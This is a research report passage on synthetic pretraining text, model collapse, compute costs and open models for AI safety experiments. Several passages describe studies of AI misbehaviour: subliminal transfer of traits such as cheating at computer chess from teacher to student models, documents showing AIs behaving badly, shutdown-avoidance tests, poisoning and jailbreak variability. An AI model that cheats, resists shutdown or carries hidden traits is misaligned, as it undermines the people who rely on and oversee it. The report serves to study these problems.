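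| Format of the synthetic text | Synthetic text only | Half synthetic, half web |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems with solutions | 15.2 | 15.3 |
| Tables with a question | 13.7 | 14.8 |
| Frequently asked questions | 13.1 | 14.5 |
| Tutorials | 12.3 | 14.3 |

The same filtered web pages without rewriting scored 11.8, and DCLM, the best ordinary corpus in the comparison, scored 13.8. Mixing beat synthetic text alone in every format, though the difference was tiny for maths problems. When the team varied the synthetic share from 10 to 90%, every mixture beat DCLM, and the best were 60 to 80% synthetic.

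That is much more than the roughly 30% that Kang and colleagues recommend. Most of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what was measured. Question-and-answer text resembles a test, so it can raise test scores without making a model better at predicting what people write. Niklaus and colleagues themselves warn against confusing the two. For a safety experiment that depends on how people write about a subject, the lower figure is the more cautious choice.

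Results for larger models also favour mixtures. Su and colleagues trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each. The model trained on the highest-quality part of Nemotron-CC, nearly half of which is synthetic, scored 59.0 on the MMLU exam questions, compared with 53.4 for the one trained on DCLM. Better page selection also contributed to this gain. A model they trained on 15 trillion tokens beat Llama 3.1 8B by 5 points on MMLU, but by only half a point on average across ten tests.

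DatologyAI's *BeyondWeb* (2025) reports an average benchmark score of 63.7% for an 8-billion-parameter model whose training text was 40% synthetic, compared with 56.6% for a model trained only on a lightly filtered web corpus. DatologyAI, which sells data curation, rephrased better pages than those in the comparison corpus, so rephrasing alone accounts for only part of the 7-point difference. *BeyondWeb* also found that when good text was scarce, having a model continue existing pages was hardly better than repeating them. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) found a limit too, in experiments on mathematics, where gains levelled off near 300 billion synthetic tokens.

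Niklaus and colleagues replaced half of their high-quality pages with rewritten versions of the pages that the quality filter had rated worst, and the average rose from 11.8 to 13.0. A group that loses a twentieth of its tokens by honouring opt-outs could therefore replace that volume by rewriting permitted pages that it would otherwise have thrown away.

Synthetic text helps less with everyday common sense, the weak point of the Comma models. The rewritten formats did worse than DCLM on the same two tests, HellaSwag and PIQA, and Niklaus and colleagues found that only ordinary web text restored the lost ability. Rephrasing the Common Pile would enlarge it but probably wouldn't fix this weakness.

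### Models trained on nothing else

Pleias, a French company, has gone furthest in doing without web text. *SYNTH* (2025), its article on Hugging Face, describes a corpus built from about 50,000 Wikipedia articles, which small specialised models expanded into exercises, conversations, editing tasks and worked reasoning. Pleias trained two models on fewer than 200 billion tokens of this text: Monad, with 56 million parameters, and Baguettotron, with 321 million. The company reports that models with similar or lower scores used 10 to 50 times as much data.

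A later paper on the same models, *It's All Training* (2026), describes Baguettotron as matching or trailing models trained on 80 to 700 times as many tokens. But Niklaus and colleagues found SYNTH the weakest of the synthetic corpora they tried, at 10.0 against 13.8 for DCLM. Pleias tested what SYNTH trains for, using exam questions, school mathematics and questions that require combining several documents, while Niklaus and colleagues also tested everyday common sense.

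One attraction of such a corpus for safety research is that Pleias can trace factual statements in it to a known source, so researchers have a much better idea of what a model was trained on. But Pleias concedes that fully synthetic training won't yet produce a model close to the leading ones.

### Does training on synthetic text cause model collapse?

In model collapse, text degrades as each model in a series learns from a corpus written by the previous one. Rare words and unusual facts appear a little less often in each new corpus, until they disappear and the text becomes repetitive or wrong.

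Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that language models can degrade when each is trained on the previous one's output. They fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles, had it write replacements for those articles, trained the next model on the replacements, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The damage was much smaller when they kept a tenth of the original text in every round.

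Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied the same year that people don't usually delete their old data when they add new data. In their experiments with small language models, performance got worse when each generation's text replaced the last, but not when they added it to everything that came before. They also worked out the difference exactly for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. If *E* is the error after one round, then after *n* rounds:

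- with replacement, the error is *n* × *E*, which grows without limit;
- with accumulation, it is at most (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²) × *E*, which never exceeds about 1.65 × *E*.

Kang and colleagues tested a single round of training on synthetic text at a much larger scale. They saw no sign of collapse with rephrased text, but mixtures containing generated textbooks followed the pattern the theory predicts. This difference makes sense if rephrasing, unlike free generation, preserves the variety of the original pages.

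A generator can also lose variety within one round. Niklaus and colleagues used several small models to turn web pages into maths problems. Of 10,000 outputs from Qwen 3, 7,619 began with the word "Problem", while those from SmolLM2, a Hugging Face model, had 1,897 different openings. Models trained on SmolLM2's text performed better, even though only 68% of its problems in a smaller sample had complete solutions, compared with all of Qwen's.

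The risk of model collapse is a reason to keep FineWeb and DCLM, but not a strong reason to avoid synthetic text while researchers can still mix it with those corpora. The results suggesting that collapse can be avoided all assume that the human text stays in the mixture, and the deletions that publishers demand from Common Crawl would remove some of that text.

### What does the generator add?

A company that trains on synthetic text mainly wants a capable model, but a safety researcher also needs to know whether a behaviour came from the text under study or from the model that rewrote it.

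Using a rephrased corpus could distort a repeat of the experiment on removing text about AI. The model that does the rephrasing is usually a chat model whose developer has trained it to be polite, balanced and cautious. It may turn an angry forum post about murderous machines into a calm summary of concerns about AI. The summary would keep the facts but lose the tone, which may be what influenced the original model. The chat model may also refuse to rewrite a page on dangerous biology, or leave out the dangerous part. The researchers would then start with a corpus that another developer's safety training had already filtered, so their own filter would seem less effective than it would on real web text.

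Nobody knows how large these effects are, because the performance studies measured only prediction, knowledge and reasoning. A team could check for them before training by comparing a sample of pages with their rewritten versions and counting refusals, omissions and changes of attitude. *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a different approach, which trains a model on how the documents in a corpus relate to one another and then uses it to write new ones. Because the generator learns from the corpus, it should introduce fewer habits from outside, but the method still needs a good corpus to start with.

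Researchers sometimes want synthetic text to reflect the generating model's views. Minder and colleagues wanted a language model's judgements in their corpus because they were testing whether such comments would shape another model's values.

### Subliminal learning

Readers can see the habits described so far in the text, but in 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can also pass on a trait through text that appears unrelated to it. They called this subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed everything except numbers from its output, then trained a "student" model on the result. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

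The transfer required the teacher and student to start from the same base model. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Beyond Owls* that the preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason. If two models start with identical parameters, training one to imitate the other's output on any subject tends to move its parameters in the same direction as the other's, which transfers other traits too.

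*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) has since found that the condition isn't absolute. The study used small, fully open models, mostly with 160 million parameters, that differed in known ways. It counted a run as a clear case if the student favoured the teacher's animal more than any student in a control group did.

| Teacher and student | Clear cases | Typical rise in the animal's probability, clear cases only |
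|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% of runs | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between different models is usually slight, but in one run with different starting parameters and data order, the probability rose by 61 percentage points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer through numbers between larger OLMo and Qwen models.

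A student model can pick up skills and cheating from its teacher, as well as preferences such as a liking for owls. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a student on 11,000 of its answers to unrelated requests. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27% to 44%, while a student trained on the ordinary model's answers didn't improve. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at computer chess. Students trained on its number sequences cheated in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model. Passing on the cheating required the teacher's probabilities for possible next tokens, which a downloadable corpus doesn't contain.

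Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubt that the effect is robust. LoRA fine-tunes a model with less compute by training a small add-on and leaving the model's own parameters unchanged. In their tests, the effect depended on the size of the add-on and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the prompt. One student model named the wolf 50% of the time when tested with the opening instruction used in its training, but only 13% of the time without it, compared with 9% before training. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained a whole model with a different training algorithm, so the dispute is still open.

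These results are mostly reassuring for a group that pretrains from scratch, because its model starts from fresh random parameters that it doesn't share with the generator. The risk is greater in cheaper experiments, where a group continues training from a released checkpoint. If the group has Olmo 3's chat version write the documents and then trains the Olmo 3 base model on them, it recreates the conditions in which transfer is strongest. It can avoid this by choosing a generator from another family. It can also train a control model on neutral documents from the same generator, much as Tang and colleagues did with their control students.

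Generating ordinary prose with a model from another family may not be enough to keep hidden traits from spreading. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between families through text, even after researchers had filtered out any mention of them. Prose can hint at an attitude in many more ways than numbers can. But hidden traits do not seem to build up from one generation of models to the next. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), seven traits mostly faded or held steady, and in the rare runs where one grew stronger, the model's writing got worse.

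### Why did stories about AI work when false biology failed?

Two of the safety studies described earlier added synthetic documents to their training text. Tice and colleagues considerably changed their models' choices this way, but O'Brien and colleagues failed to reduce a model's knowledge of dangerous biology.

Tice and colleagues used six models from several developers to generate 14.9 million documents, or about 11 billion tokens. Each scenario had about 2,800 documents in which an AI system behaved well and as many in which it behaved badly. The documents also explained why the AI had rejected the other option. Before post-training, only the good set reduced misaligned choices, which is some evidence that the documents' content made the difference. If the reduction had come from the generating models' own good tendencies carrying over into the text, the bad set should have reduced misaligned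 choices too.

O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two altered versions of the biology documents used to build their filter's list of terms. One version contained errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice. The other changed the text radically and kept bringing in school-level cell biology. The team mixed these documents into midtraining, hoping that a model with false beliefs would be harder to retrain than one with none. An earlier Anthropic experiment had implanted beliefs this way. But the documents often raised the filtered models' test scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better on multiple-choice questions. They also blame their method, which altered each document separately, so the errors didn't form a consistent false account.

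The two studies differ in too many ways for any single explanation to be certain. Tice and colleagues had hundreds of times as many documents, and all the documents in a set were meant to have the same effect. They also wanted to change a tendency, which a model can learn from examples, whereas O'Brien and colleagues wanted to displace precise facts. Two studies can't establish a rule, but a team planning such an experiment should at least write its documents around one consistent account and test a small batch first.

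### What does it cost?

Rephrasing has become cheap because a small generator is enough. In the maths format, models trained on text from the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 were slightly better than those trained on text from the 27-billion-parameter version. Niklaus and colleagues used a 1.7-billion-parameter generator for their FinePhrase corpus and compared its cost with that of other corpora. The table below includes REWIRE, which rewrites web pages with a much larger model. The last column assumes two dollars per processor-hour.

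| Corpus | Size in tokens | Processor-hours | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmopedia | 25 billion | Over 10,000 | Over $20,000 |
| SYNTH | 80 billion | 4,000 | $8,000 |
| REWIRE | 400 billion | 352,000 | $700,000 |
| FinePhrase | 486 billion | 14,700 | $29,000 |

Generating FinePhrase therefore took less computing than one of Tice and colleagues' training runs. These figures leave out preliminary experiments. Pleias used 20,000 processor-hours for its whole project, five times the table's figure for SYNTH, and Niklaus and colleagues generated more than a trillion tokens before settling on their method. Other groups can download the finished corpora for free, but if they need something different, such as a rephrased corpus without any text about AI, they have to filter an existing one or generate their own.

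### May researchers use and share the text?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all had terms that forbid customers to use their models' output to build competing models. Whether a 7-billion-parameter model for safety research competes with ChatGPT is a matter of interpretation, and a cautious university lawyer may advise against the risk. Safety researchers do use these services. Tice and colleagues, for example, generated text with six models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Open-weight models are the safer choice. Pleias reports that Qwen, DeepSeek and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS no longer restrict what people do with their output.

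Permission from the developer doesn't settle the copyright question. If a model rewrites the flood article as a list of questions, the facts are free for anyone to use, but a close paraphrase may still infringe the newspaper's copyright. The generator may also reproduce passages memorised from other copyrighted work. Kandpal and colleagues left generated text out of the Common Pile because nobody has established whether people may openly license the output of a model trained on unlicensed text. Writing about an earlier Pleias corpus with 30 billion generated words, the software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2024) said that if the generating models had learned from unlicensed data, this could be seen as "a form of copyright laundering".

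Pleias argues that openly licensed sources combined with unrestricted generators make a corpus releasable in most countries. Its sources meet the first condition, since it credits and republishes the Wikipedia text it used. But its generators are the kind that Kandpal and colleagues worry about. A group could avoid this problem by generating text with a Comma model, which was trained only on openly licensed text. Comma has not been trained to follow instructions, so the group would first have to train it to rewrite documents, using examples that no other language model had written.

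## Is data or computing power the tighter limit?

A group that has enough permitted or synthetic text still has to pay for the computing power to train on it. Most independent researchers would run out of money long before they ran out of ordinary web text. Text becomes the tighter limit when a group accepts only openly licensed documents, or when its question depends on a kind of text that is no longer being added to open corpora.

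### What does one safety run cost?

Training a model takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations while the model makes its prediction, and in about four more while the training software works out how to adjust it. The models in *Deep Ignorance* and *Alignment Pretraining* had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, so each run needed:

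6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion ≈ 2.3 × 10²² operations

Both teams measured their computing in hours on Nvidia's H100, a GPU (the kind of processor that trains most language models). An H100 running at its top speed of 989 trillion operations per second would need about 6,400 hours for this run. Tice and colleagues report about 20,000 hours, so their chips averaged roughly a third of top speed. That is plausible because GPUs spend much of their time moving data and waiting for one another.

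O'Brien and colleagues measured their runs more closely. Their software saved memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later, which raised the 6 in the formula to 8.32. The chips ran at 56% of top speed, counting this extra work. Each run took 15,632 GPU-hours, or about five days on 128 H100s. Tice and colleagues used much longer passages in midtraining, which may explain part of the difference.

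EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026, an index of actual H100 rentals was at $2.74 per hour and the median advertised price was $3.53. Both are well above the $2 that Ettinger and colleagues assumed for Olmo 3 in 2025.

| Experiment | H100-hours | At $2.74 | At $3.53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 20,000 | $55,000 | $71,000 |
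| Four models to compare | 80,000 | $219,000 | $282,000 |
| Four models, three runs of each | 240,000 | $658,000 | $847,000 |

H100 rental prices were still rising at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

A whole project costs more than its published runs. O'Brien and colleagues released four pretraining checkpoints and eight models midtrained from them. At the speed they measured, these took about 68,000 H100-hours, which would cost $187,000 at the lower October price. But the team did its pretraining under a $476,000 contract. It may have paid a higher hourly rate, and some of the money presumably went on trial runs, failed starts and idle time.

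### When would a larger run exhaust the text?

Training a model with ten times as many parameters on ten times as many tokens takes a hundred times as much computation. A run with 69 billion parameters and 5.5 trillion tokens would use about twice the computation that went into the larger Olmo 3 model. It would take about 2 million H100-hours and cost $5.5 million, so a comparison of four such models would cost $22 million.

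At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, a training run that costs ten times as much needs only about three times as much text. The next table shows the largest model a group could train on each corpus without repeating any text, using the safety studies' ratio of about 80 tokens per parameter.

| Corpus | Tokens | Largest model | Cost of that run at $2.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Pile, filtered | 0.46 trillion | 6 billion parameters | $38,000 |
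| DCLM-Baseline | 3.8 trillion | 48 billion | $2.6 million |
| FineWeb-Edu after opt-outs | 4.5 trillion | 56 billion | $3.7 million |
| FineWeb-Edu before opt-outs | 4.9 trillion | 61 billion | $4.3 million |
| FineWeb | 15 trillion | 188 billion | $41 million |

Honouring the opt-outs of January 2025 therefore does not reduce the amount of text that a group with $100,000 can use, though it would for a group with $4 million per run. Some university groups, however, can afford enough computing power to exhaust the openly licensed Common Pile.

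The figure in the FineWeb row is too high, since only 4 trillion tokens were left when its makers removed near-copies across all snapshots. A run of 5.5 trillion tokens would repeat a good deal of text even with the largest of these corpora. A group could avoid this by training the 69-billion-parameter model on fewer tokens. The model needs only 1.4 trillion by the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, and DCLM contains well over that.

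### How often can a model reread the same text?

Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues studied repetition in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), using about 400 training runs with models of up to 9 billion parameters. Up to four passes through a corpus were almost as good as the same amount of new text. After that each pass added less, and eventually more passes added nothing. They fitted a formula for how much new text a repeated corpus is worth. If a corpus has *U* different tokens and the model rereads them *R* times after the first pass, the value is:

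*U* × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−*R*/15.4))]

With four passes, *R* is 3 and the corpus is worth 3.7 times its size in new tokens. More passes can never raise that above 16.4 times. Training for 5.5 trillion tokens on the Common Pile would take 12 passes and be worth about 4.1 trillion new tokens, so roughly a quarter of the computing would be wasted.

This makes the shortage of openly licensed text less serious than it appears from the table. With four passes over the data, the Common Pile's limit rises to a model with about 23 billion parameters, at a cost of $600,000. But the formula describes how well a model predicts ordinary text. Safety researchers can't use it to determine whether training on one story about AI four times has the same effect on a model's choices as training on four different stories.

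Repetition also occurs in experiments that have plenty of text. After Tice and colleagues filtered out writing about AI, 453.5 billion of their 500 billion pretraining tokens remained. They replaced the rest by repeating documents they had kept, although DCLM had more text available. The filtered model therefore differed from the unfiltered one both in its training data about AI and in how often other documents were repeated. The repetition is unlikely to matter at such a low level.

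### How much computing power do academics have?

Academics typically work with a handful of GPUs. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academics, most of them doctoral students, at 35 institutions in April 2024. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and the better-equipped could use four for weeks or up to 16 for days. Only 10% had access to H100s, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Just 17% pretrained models, all of which had fewer than a billion parameters.

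The survey recruited people through word of mouth, Twitter and university Slack channels, so its percentages are rough. But the team also measured how long training would take on such machines. With well-tuned software, four A100s (the generation before the H100) could train the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model in 170 days. Pythia was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so training on 550 billion would take more than ten months per model, and a controlled comparison needs at least two models.

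Larger surveys had similar results. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023) covers 312 people who work on language processing, about 62% of whom had fewer than eight GPUs. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers and also examined 5,889 papers that eight conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. Most projects used one to eight GPUs, and the median accepted paper used four. Studies of pretraining used significantly more.

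Those figures leave out people who never wrote a paper because they lacked the machines. They may also understate how much computing power a project needs. Hao and colleagues could compare the published number of GPUs with the authors' own answers for 140 papers. In 46% of these, the project had used more GPUs than the paper reported, often for experiments left out of the final version.

Some academics don't want more computing power. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a report from a US government workshop, predicts that few researchers will need hundreds of GPUs for weeks, while many will need four to eight. A 2023 survey by CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, found that researchers who already used a lot of computing power worried most about getting enough. More of them chose grant money than computing time as useful government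 help. Safety groups that pretrain models are among the few heavy users, so a programme designed for the average researcher may not suit them.

### Shared research compute in late 2026

The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in 2024, supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026). *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, 2026) lists federally funded machines with 1,360 H100-generation GPUs and many older ones. If those 1,360 GPUs had run continuously for the pilot alone for those two and a half years, each team or educator could have had about 33,000 GPU-hours, enough for one and a half safety runs. Other programmes share some of these machines, so the real average was lower.

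Universities, non-profits, government agencies and some start-ups in the US can apply for computing time through the NAIRR Pilot, according to ALCF's *NAIRR Program*. Applicants write a proposal of up to three pages, hear back within three months, and must use their time within a year. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025), a set of training slides from the organisers, includes a model application for 50,000 GPU-hours. That many hours on A100s equals about 25,000 on H100s, since the applicants found H100s twice as fast. Granted AI, a site that lists grants, values awards at $30,000 to $500,000. The largest would pay for nine safety runs and the smallest for less than one.

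The programme welcomes at least some safety work. Its 2024 call, reproduced in the University of Rhode Island's *NAIRR Pilot Resource Requests to Advance AI Research* (2024), named AI safety as a priority. By January 2026 the programme listed "interpretability, security and trust" as a focus area instead, which would still cover research on backdoors or data filtering.

NAIRR is becoming permanent, but its future capacity is uncertain. In September 2026 the US National Science Foundation awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre. UC San Diego's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes the centre's tasks as coordination, a shared portal and user support, so the award doesn't buy new GPUs. Amazon, Google and Nvidia had already paused the cloud computing they contributed to the pilot in January. The NSF has also announced state and regional computing hubs.

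Several European machines are much larger. The GH200 in the table below combines a GPU of the H100 generation with a conventional processor.

| Resource | Capacity | Who can use it | Safety-related work |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR, US | 1,360 H100-class GPUs, plus older ones | Researchers at eligible US organisations | Interpretability, security and trust are a focus area |
| Isambard-AI, Bristol | 5,448 GH200s | Mainly UK researchers and companies | Tampering tests in *Deep Ignorance*, training for *Alignment Pretraining* |
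| Alps, Lugano | 10,752 GH200s | Mainly Swiss institutions and their partners | Apertus, early and late comments (Minder and colleagues) |
| JUPITER, Jülich, part of EuroHPC | About 24,000 GH200s | Researchers and companies in participating European countries | None of the studies discussed here |
| Allen Institute | $152 million in grants | Its own staff and partners | Olmo 3 and its training data |

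EuroHPC is a joint programme of the EU and other European countries, and JUPITER is its largest machine. EuroHPC can award enough computing time for serious pretraining. In 2024, four companies that won a European competition for building language models shared 8 million GPU-hours on two of its older machines.

A public computer can handle a large training run if its owners give the project priority, as the Swiss machine's owners did for Apertus. By the same arithmetic as before, the larger Apertus model took about 5.5 million H100-hours, worth $15 million at October's price. Isambard-AI could finish the hypothetical run with 69 billion parameters in about two weeks if it did nothing else. A safety group is unlikely to get a whole national computer for that long, and comparing four such models would take about eight weeks.

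The Allen Institute's 2025 funding from the National Science Foundation and Nvidia pays for it to build open models for everyone, so an outside group can't apply for computing time to run its own experiment. Philanthropy has also paid for some shared computing. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, opened a free cluster of 256 A100s to safety researchers. The cluster is about as powerful as the 128 H100s O'Brien and colleagues used to train their models, but many projects had to share it.

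### Where did the main safety studies get their computing?

None of the largest safety studies ran on an ordinary university cluster. An Anthropic researcher ran the full poisoning experiments for Souly and colleagues, and Minder and colleagues used the Alps supercomputer.

O'Brien and colleagues got their computing power from several sources. They rented the H100s for pretraining, built their filters on GPUs that the cloud company CoreWeave had donated to EleutherAI, and ran their tampering tests on Isambard. A single filtering pass over the corpus took a day and a half on 80 H100s, or nearly 3,000 GPU-hours. That step alone took more computing power than many academics can get.

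Tice and colleagues pretrained three models and reused O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered checkpoint. The pretraining took about 60,000 H100-hours, more than twice the amount in NAIRR's model application. They thank the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing, which runs Isambard, along with a private supporter and an organisation called Cambridge Inference.

Public computing therefore made some of this work possible, as did donations, a large rental contract and an AI company's own machines. A group without contacts at a company or a national computing centre would have found it much harder to start.

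### Do compute grants solve the problem?

A grant of computing time doesn't include any right to use text. A university with a NAIRR award has no more permission to use the newspaper's flood article than it had before. If the article never reached Common Crawl, the university also has no copy to train on.

Grant conditions can even make licensed text harder to use. NAIRR applicants must declare proprietary datasets and other restrictions on access, and must publish the products of their research. A group that licensed a newspaper's archive could train on it and publish its findings. But if the funders counted the corpus as a research product, the group would have to break either its licence or the conditions of its grant. Open corpora avoid this conflict, so public computing is more useful to researchers while such corpora exist.

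Unaffiliated researchers have a more basic problem, because everyone on a NAIRR project has to work through an eligible organisation in the US and applicants need an institutional email address. Michael and Middelkoop's slides rule out Gmail. Of the three researchers who wanted to publish a filtered corpus, the US non-profit could apply, while the German university would have to look to EuroHPC or a German computing centre. The researcher without an employer would first need an institution to take her on, even if she had all the text she needed.

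Experience also counts when teams apply for computing time. According to Michael and Middelkoop, a common weakness of proposals is that they don't show the team has worked at a similar scale. Asking for this evidence is a sensible way to avoid wasting scarce machines, but it favours groups that have pretrained before. NAIRR helps newcomers by offering start-up awards, which arrive within about two weeks and last up to three months, so that they can test their software and measure what they need.

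Access to national research computers also tends to go to institutions that are already strong. Allen and Taufer report that between 2014 and 2023, the most research-intensive US universities accounted for about 71% of users and roughly three quarters of the computing time. This may partly reflect where most of the computing research happens. Allen and Taufer add that smaller institutions often lack staff to help with proposals, so researchers there must spend more of their own time to compete.

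### What would more text or more computing change?

The published studies are good evidence that computing power, rather than data, limited their teams. O'Brien and colleagues stopped at 550 billion tokens because of "logistical and financial considerations". Tice and colleagues couldn't afford repeat runs, and chose several weak models over a smaller number of capable ones. Both teams took their pretraining text from DCLM, which holds more than seven times as much text as either used.

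A similar team would gain almost nothing from a second corpus as large as DCLM, but twice as many GPU-hours would let it repeat every run and check whether a difference of a few percentage points was real. Computing power is also the tighter limit for most of the academics in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey, who could download FineWeb but would need years to train on a small part of it.

But this evidence is biased, because researchers can publish a study that reports a shortage of computing power only if they had enough text to start it. A team that wanted to know how this year's reporting on AI affects a model, but couldn't collect that reporting, would have published nothing. No amount of computing power would have helped that team or supplied the medical text that Rathi and Radford's early experiments lacked.

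Computing usually gets cheaper as chips and software improve, despite the recent rise in rental prices. EleutherAI trained its one-billion-parameter Pythia model on 64 GPUs in three days, and Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that better software could do the same job on four GPUs in 18 days, using well under half the GPU time. A group that can't afford a training run this year may be able to by 2029. By then, a news story or forum thread that no open crawler saved in 2026 may have been edited, deleted or moved behind a login. Money for computing is more useful to most groups today, but saving the text is more urgent.

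## When is a model trained by someone else enough?

A group that can't pay for a pretraining run can sometimes use a model that someone else has trained. If the model is fully open, outsiders can examine the run, compare it with a new one or continue it. This works well for finding out where a behaviour came from or what happens when a model is trained on new text, but badly for finding out what the model would have been like without some of the text it has already been trained on.

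### What can researchers do with a released run?

Suppose a fully open model often picks the misaligned option in questions about avoiding a shutdown. A researcher can test 20 checkpoints on the same questions to see whether the tendency grew slowly or appeared suddenly during midtraining. If the developers also published the order of the training documents, as EleutherAI did for Pythia, she can look up which ones were used between two checkpoints. That narrows down which documents might have caused the change, but she would still need a training experiment to confirm that any of them did.

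A published corpus also lets a researcher work backwards from a single answer to the training data. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) runs OLMoTrace, a tool that marks the parts of an Olmo model's answer that appear word for word in the training data and links to the documents containing them. Ai2 credits its open releases with helping independent researchers find unintended behaviours, gaps in medical knowledge and reused human writing. Exact matching is good at catching copied text, but it misses documents that influenced an answer without sharing its wording.

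The third use is to continue training from a checkpoint on new text, which can be very cheap. Tice and colleagues trained a finished model on an extra billion tokens. At the speed of their full runs, this should take about 36 H100-hours and cost $100 at October's lower rental price. Post-training the resulting model costs more, since the first stage alone used about 4 billion tokens, which would cost roughly $400. The extra training and that first stage would together take about four days on the four A100s that a well-equipped academic might have.

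By the end of pretraining, each update changes the parameters very little, so a team that continues the run usually has to raise the learning rate before new text has much effect. Raising it can change the model whatever the text is. A careful team therefore continues a second copy on ordinary text and compares the two copies with each other instead of with the original checkpoint.

### How one study borrowed its baseline

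Tice and colleagues compared four models. The baseline needed only ordinary web text, so they took the unfiltered model that O'Brien and colleagues had released, gave it new midtraining, and pretrained only the other three. If every token took the same amount of compute, this saved about 18,000 H100-hours, worth $50,000 at October's price.

For a fair comparison, the other models had to match the borrowed one in size, use the same 500 billion tokens of DCLM, and share its architecture, which O'Brien and colleagues had taken from Pythia, a 2023 model family. The context window during pretraining was only 2,048 tokens. The alignment team might have preferred a more capable model, but then it would have had to pay for a fourth run.

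The checkpoint alone would not have been enough. If its makers had kept the training text secret, a difference between the baseline and the filtered model could have come from an unknown difference between the corpora. Kyle O'Brien's work on both studies probably also helped. An outside team would have had to reconstruct the training settings from the paper and the published code.

A borrowed baseline is also a single run, and two runs of the same recipe can produce different models. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) tests how much this matters for safety. It uses DataDecide, a large set of small models that Ai2 trained on 25 corpora, repeating each recipe with different random starting points. The study did its own post-training on models with 150 million to 1 billion parameters, using other data from Ai2 and a public computing centre in Taiwan. A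 jailbreak that broke one model sometimes failed on another from a different run of the same data recipe. A gap between a borrowed baseline and one new model may therefore be partly due to chance, so researchers who borrow a baseline still need repeat runs.

### Which fully open models are available in late 2026?

Pythia was the first model family that many researchers used in this way. It is still convenient because so much earlier work is about it, but it is dated. Its largest model scores about as well as guessing on the MMLU exam questions, according to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, which presents five small new models as Pythia's successor.

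| Family and maker | Parameters | Training tokens | What outsiders can get | Safety work that used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, EleutherAI (2023) | 70 million to 12 billion | About 300 billion | Models, checkpoints, code; the corpus only in unofficial or partial copies | Poisoning (Souly and colleagues), subliminal learning (Tang and colleagues) |
| Deep Ignorance, EleutherAI and UK AI Security Institute (2025) | 6.9 billion | 550 billion | Models with and without biology, data mixtures, filtering code | Text about AI (Tice and colleagues) |
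| Olmo 3, Ai2 (2025) | 7 and 32 billion | About 6 trillion | Models, checkpoints, data, code, logs | Post-training data for Tice and colleagues; older Olmo models for subliminal learning |
| Olmicro, Ai2 (November 2026) | 275 million to 2.7 billion | 0.6 to 5.3 trillion | Models, 1,707 checkpoints, data, code | Too new |
| Apertus 1.5, Swiss universities (October 2026) | 8 and 70 billion | 19 and 17 trillion | Models, checkpoints, code, list of public datasets | None discussed here |
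| Marin, led from Stanford (2025) | 8 and 32 billion | About 13 and 6 trillion | Models, data, code, records of experiments | None discussed here |

Apertus 1.5 was itself made by continued training. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) explain in *Apertus 1.5* that the team trained its 2025 models on another 4 trillion tokens (2 trillion for the larger model) of text, images and audio instead of starting again. Users must accept a usage policy to download the finished models. Marin publishes more of its process than the others do. *Stanford's Marin foundation model* (Kilaru and Hall, 2025) describes it as an "open lab" that shares its experiments as well as the finished model, which should save other teams from repeating its mistakes.

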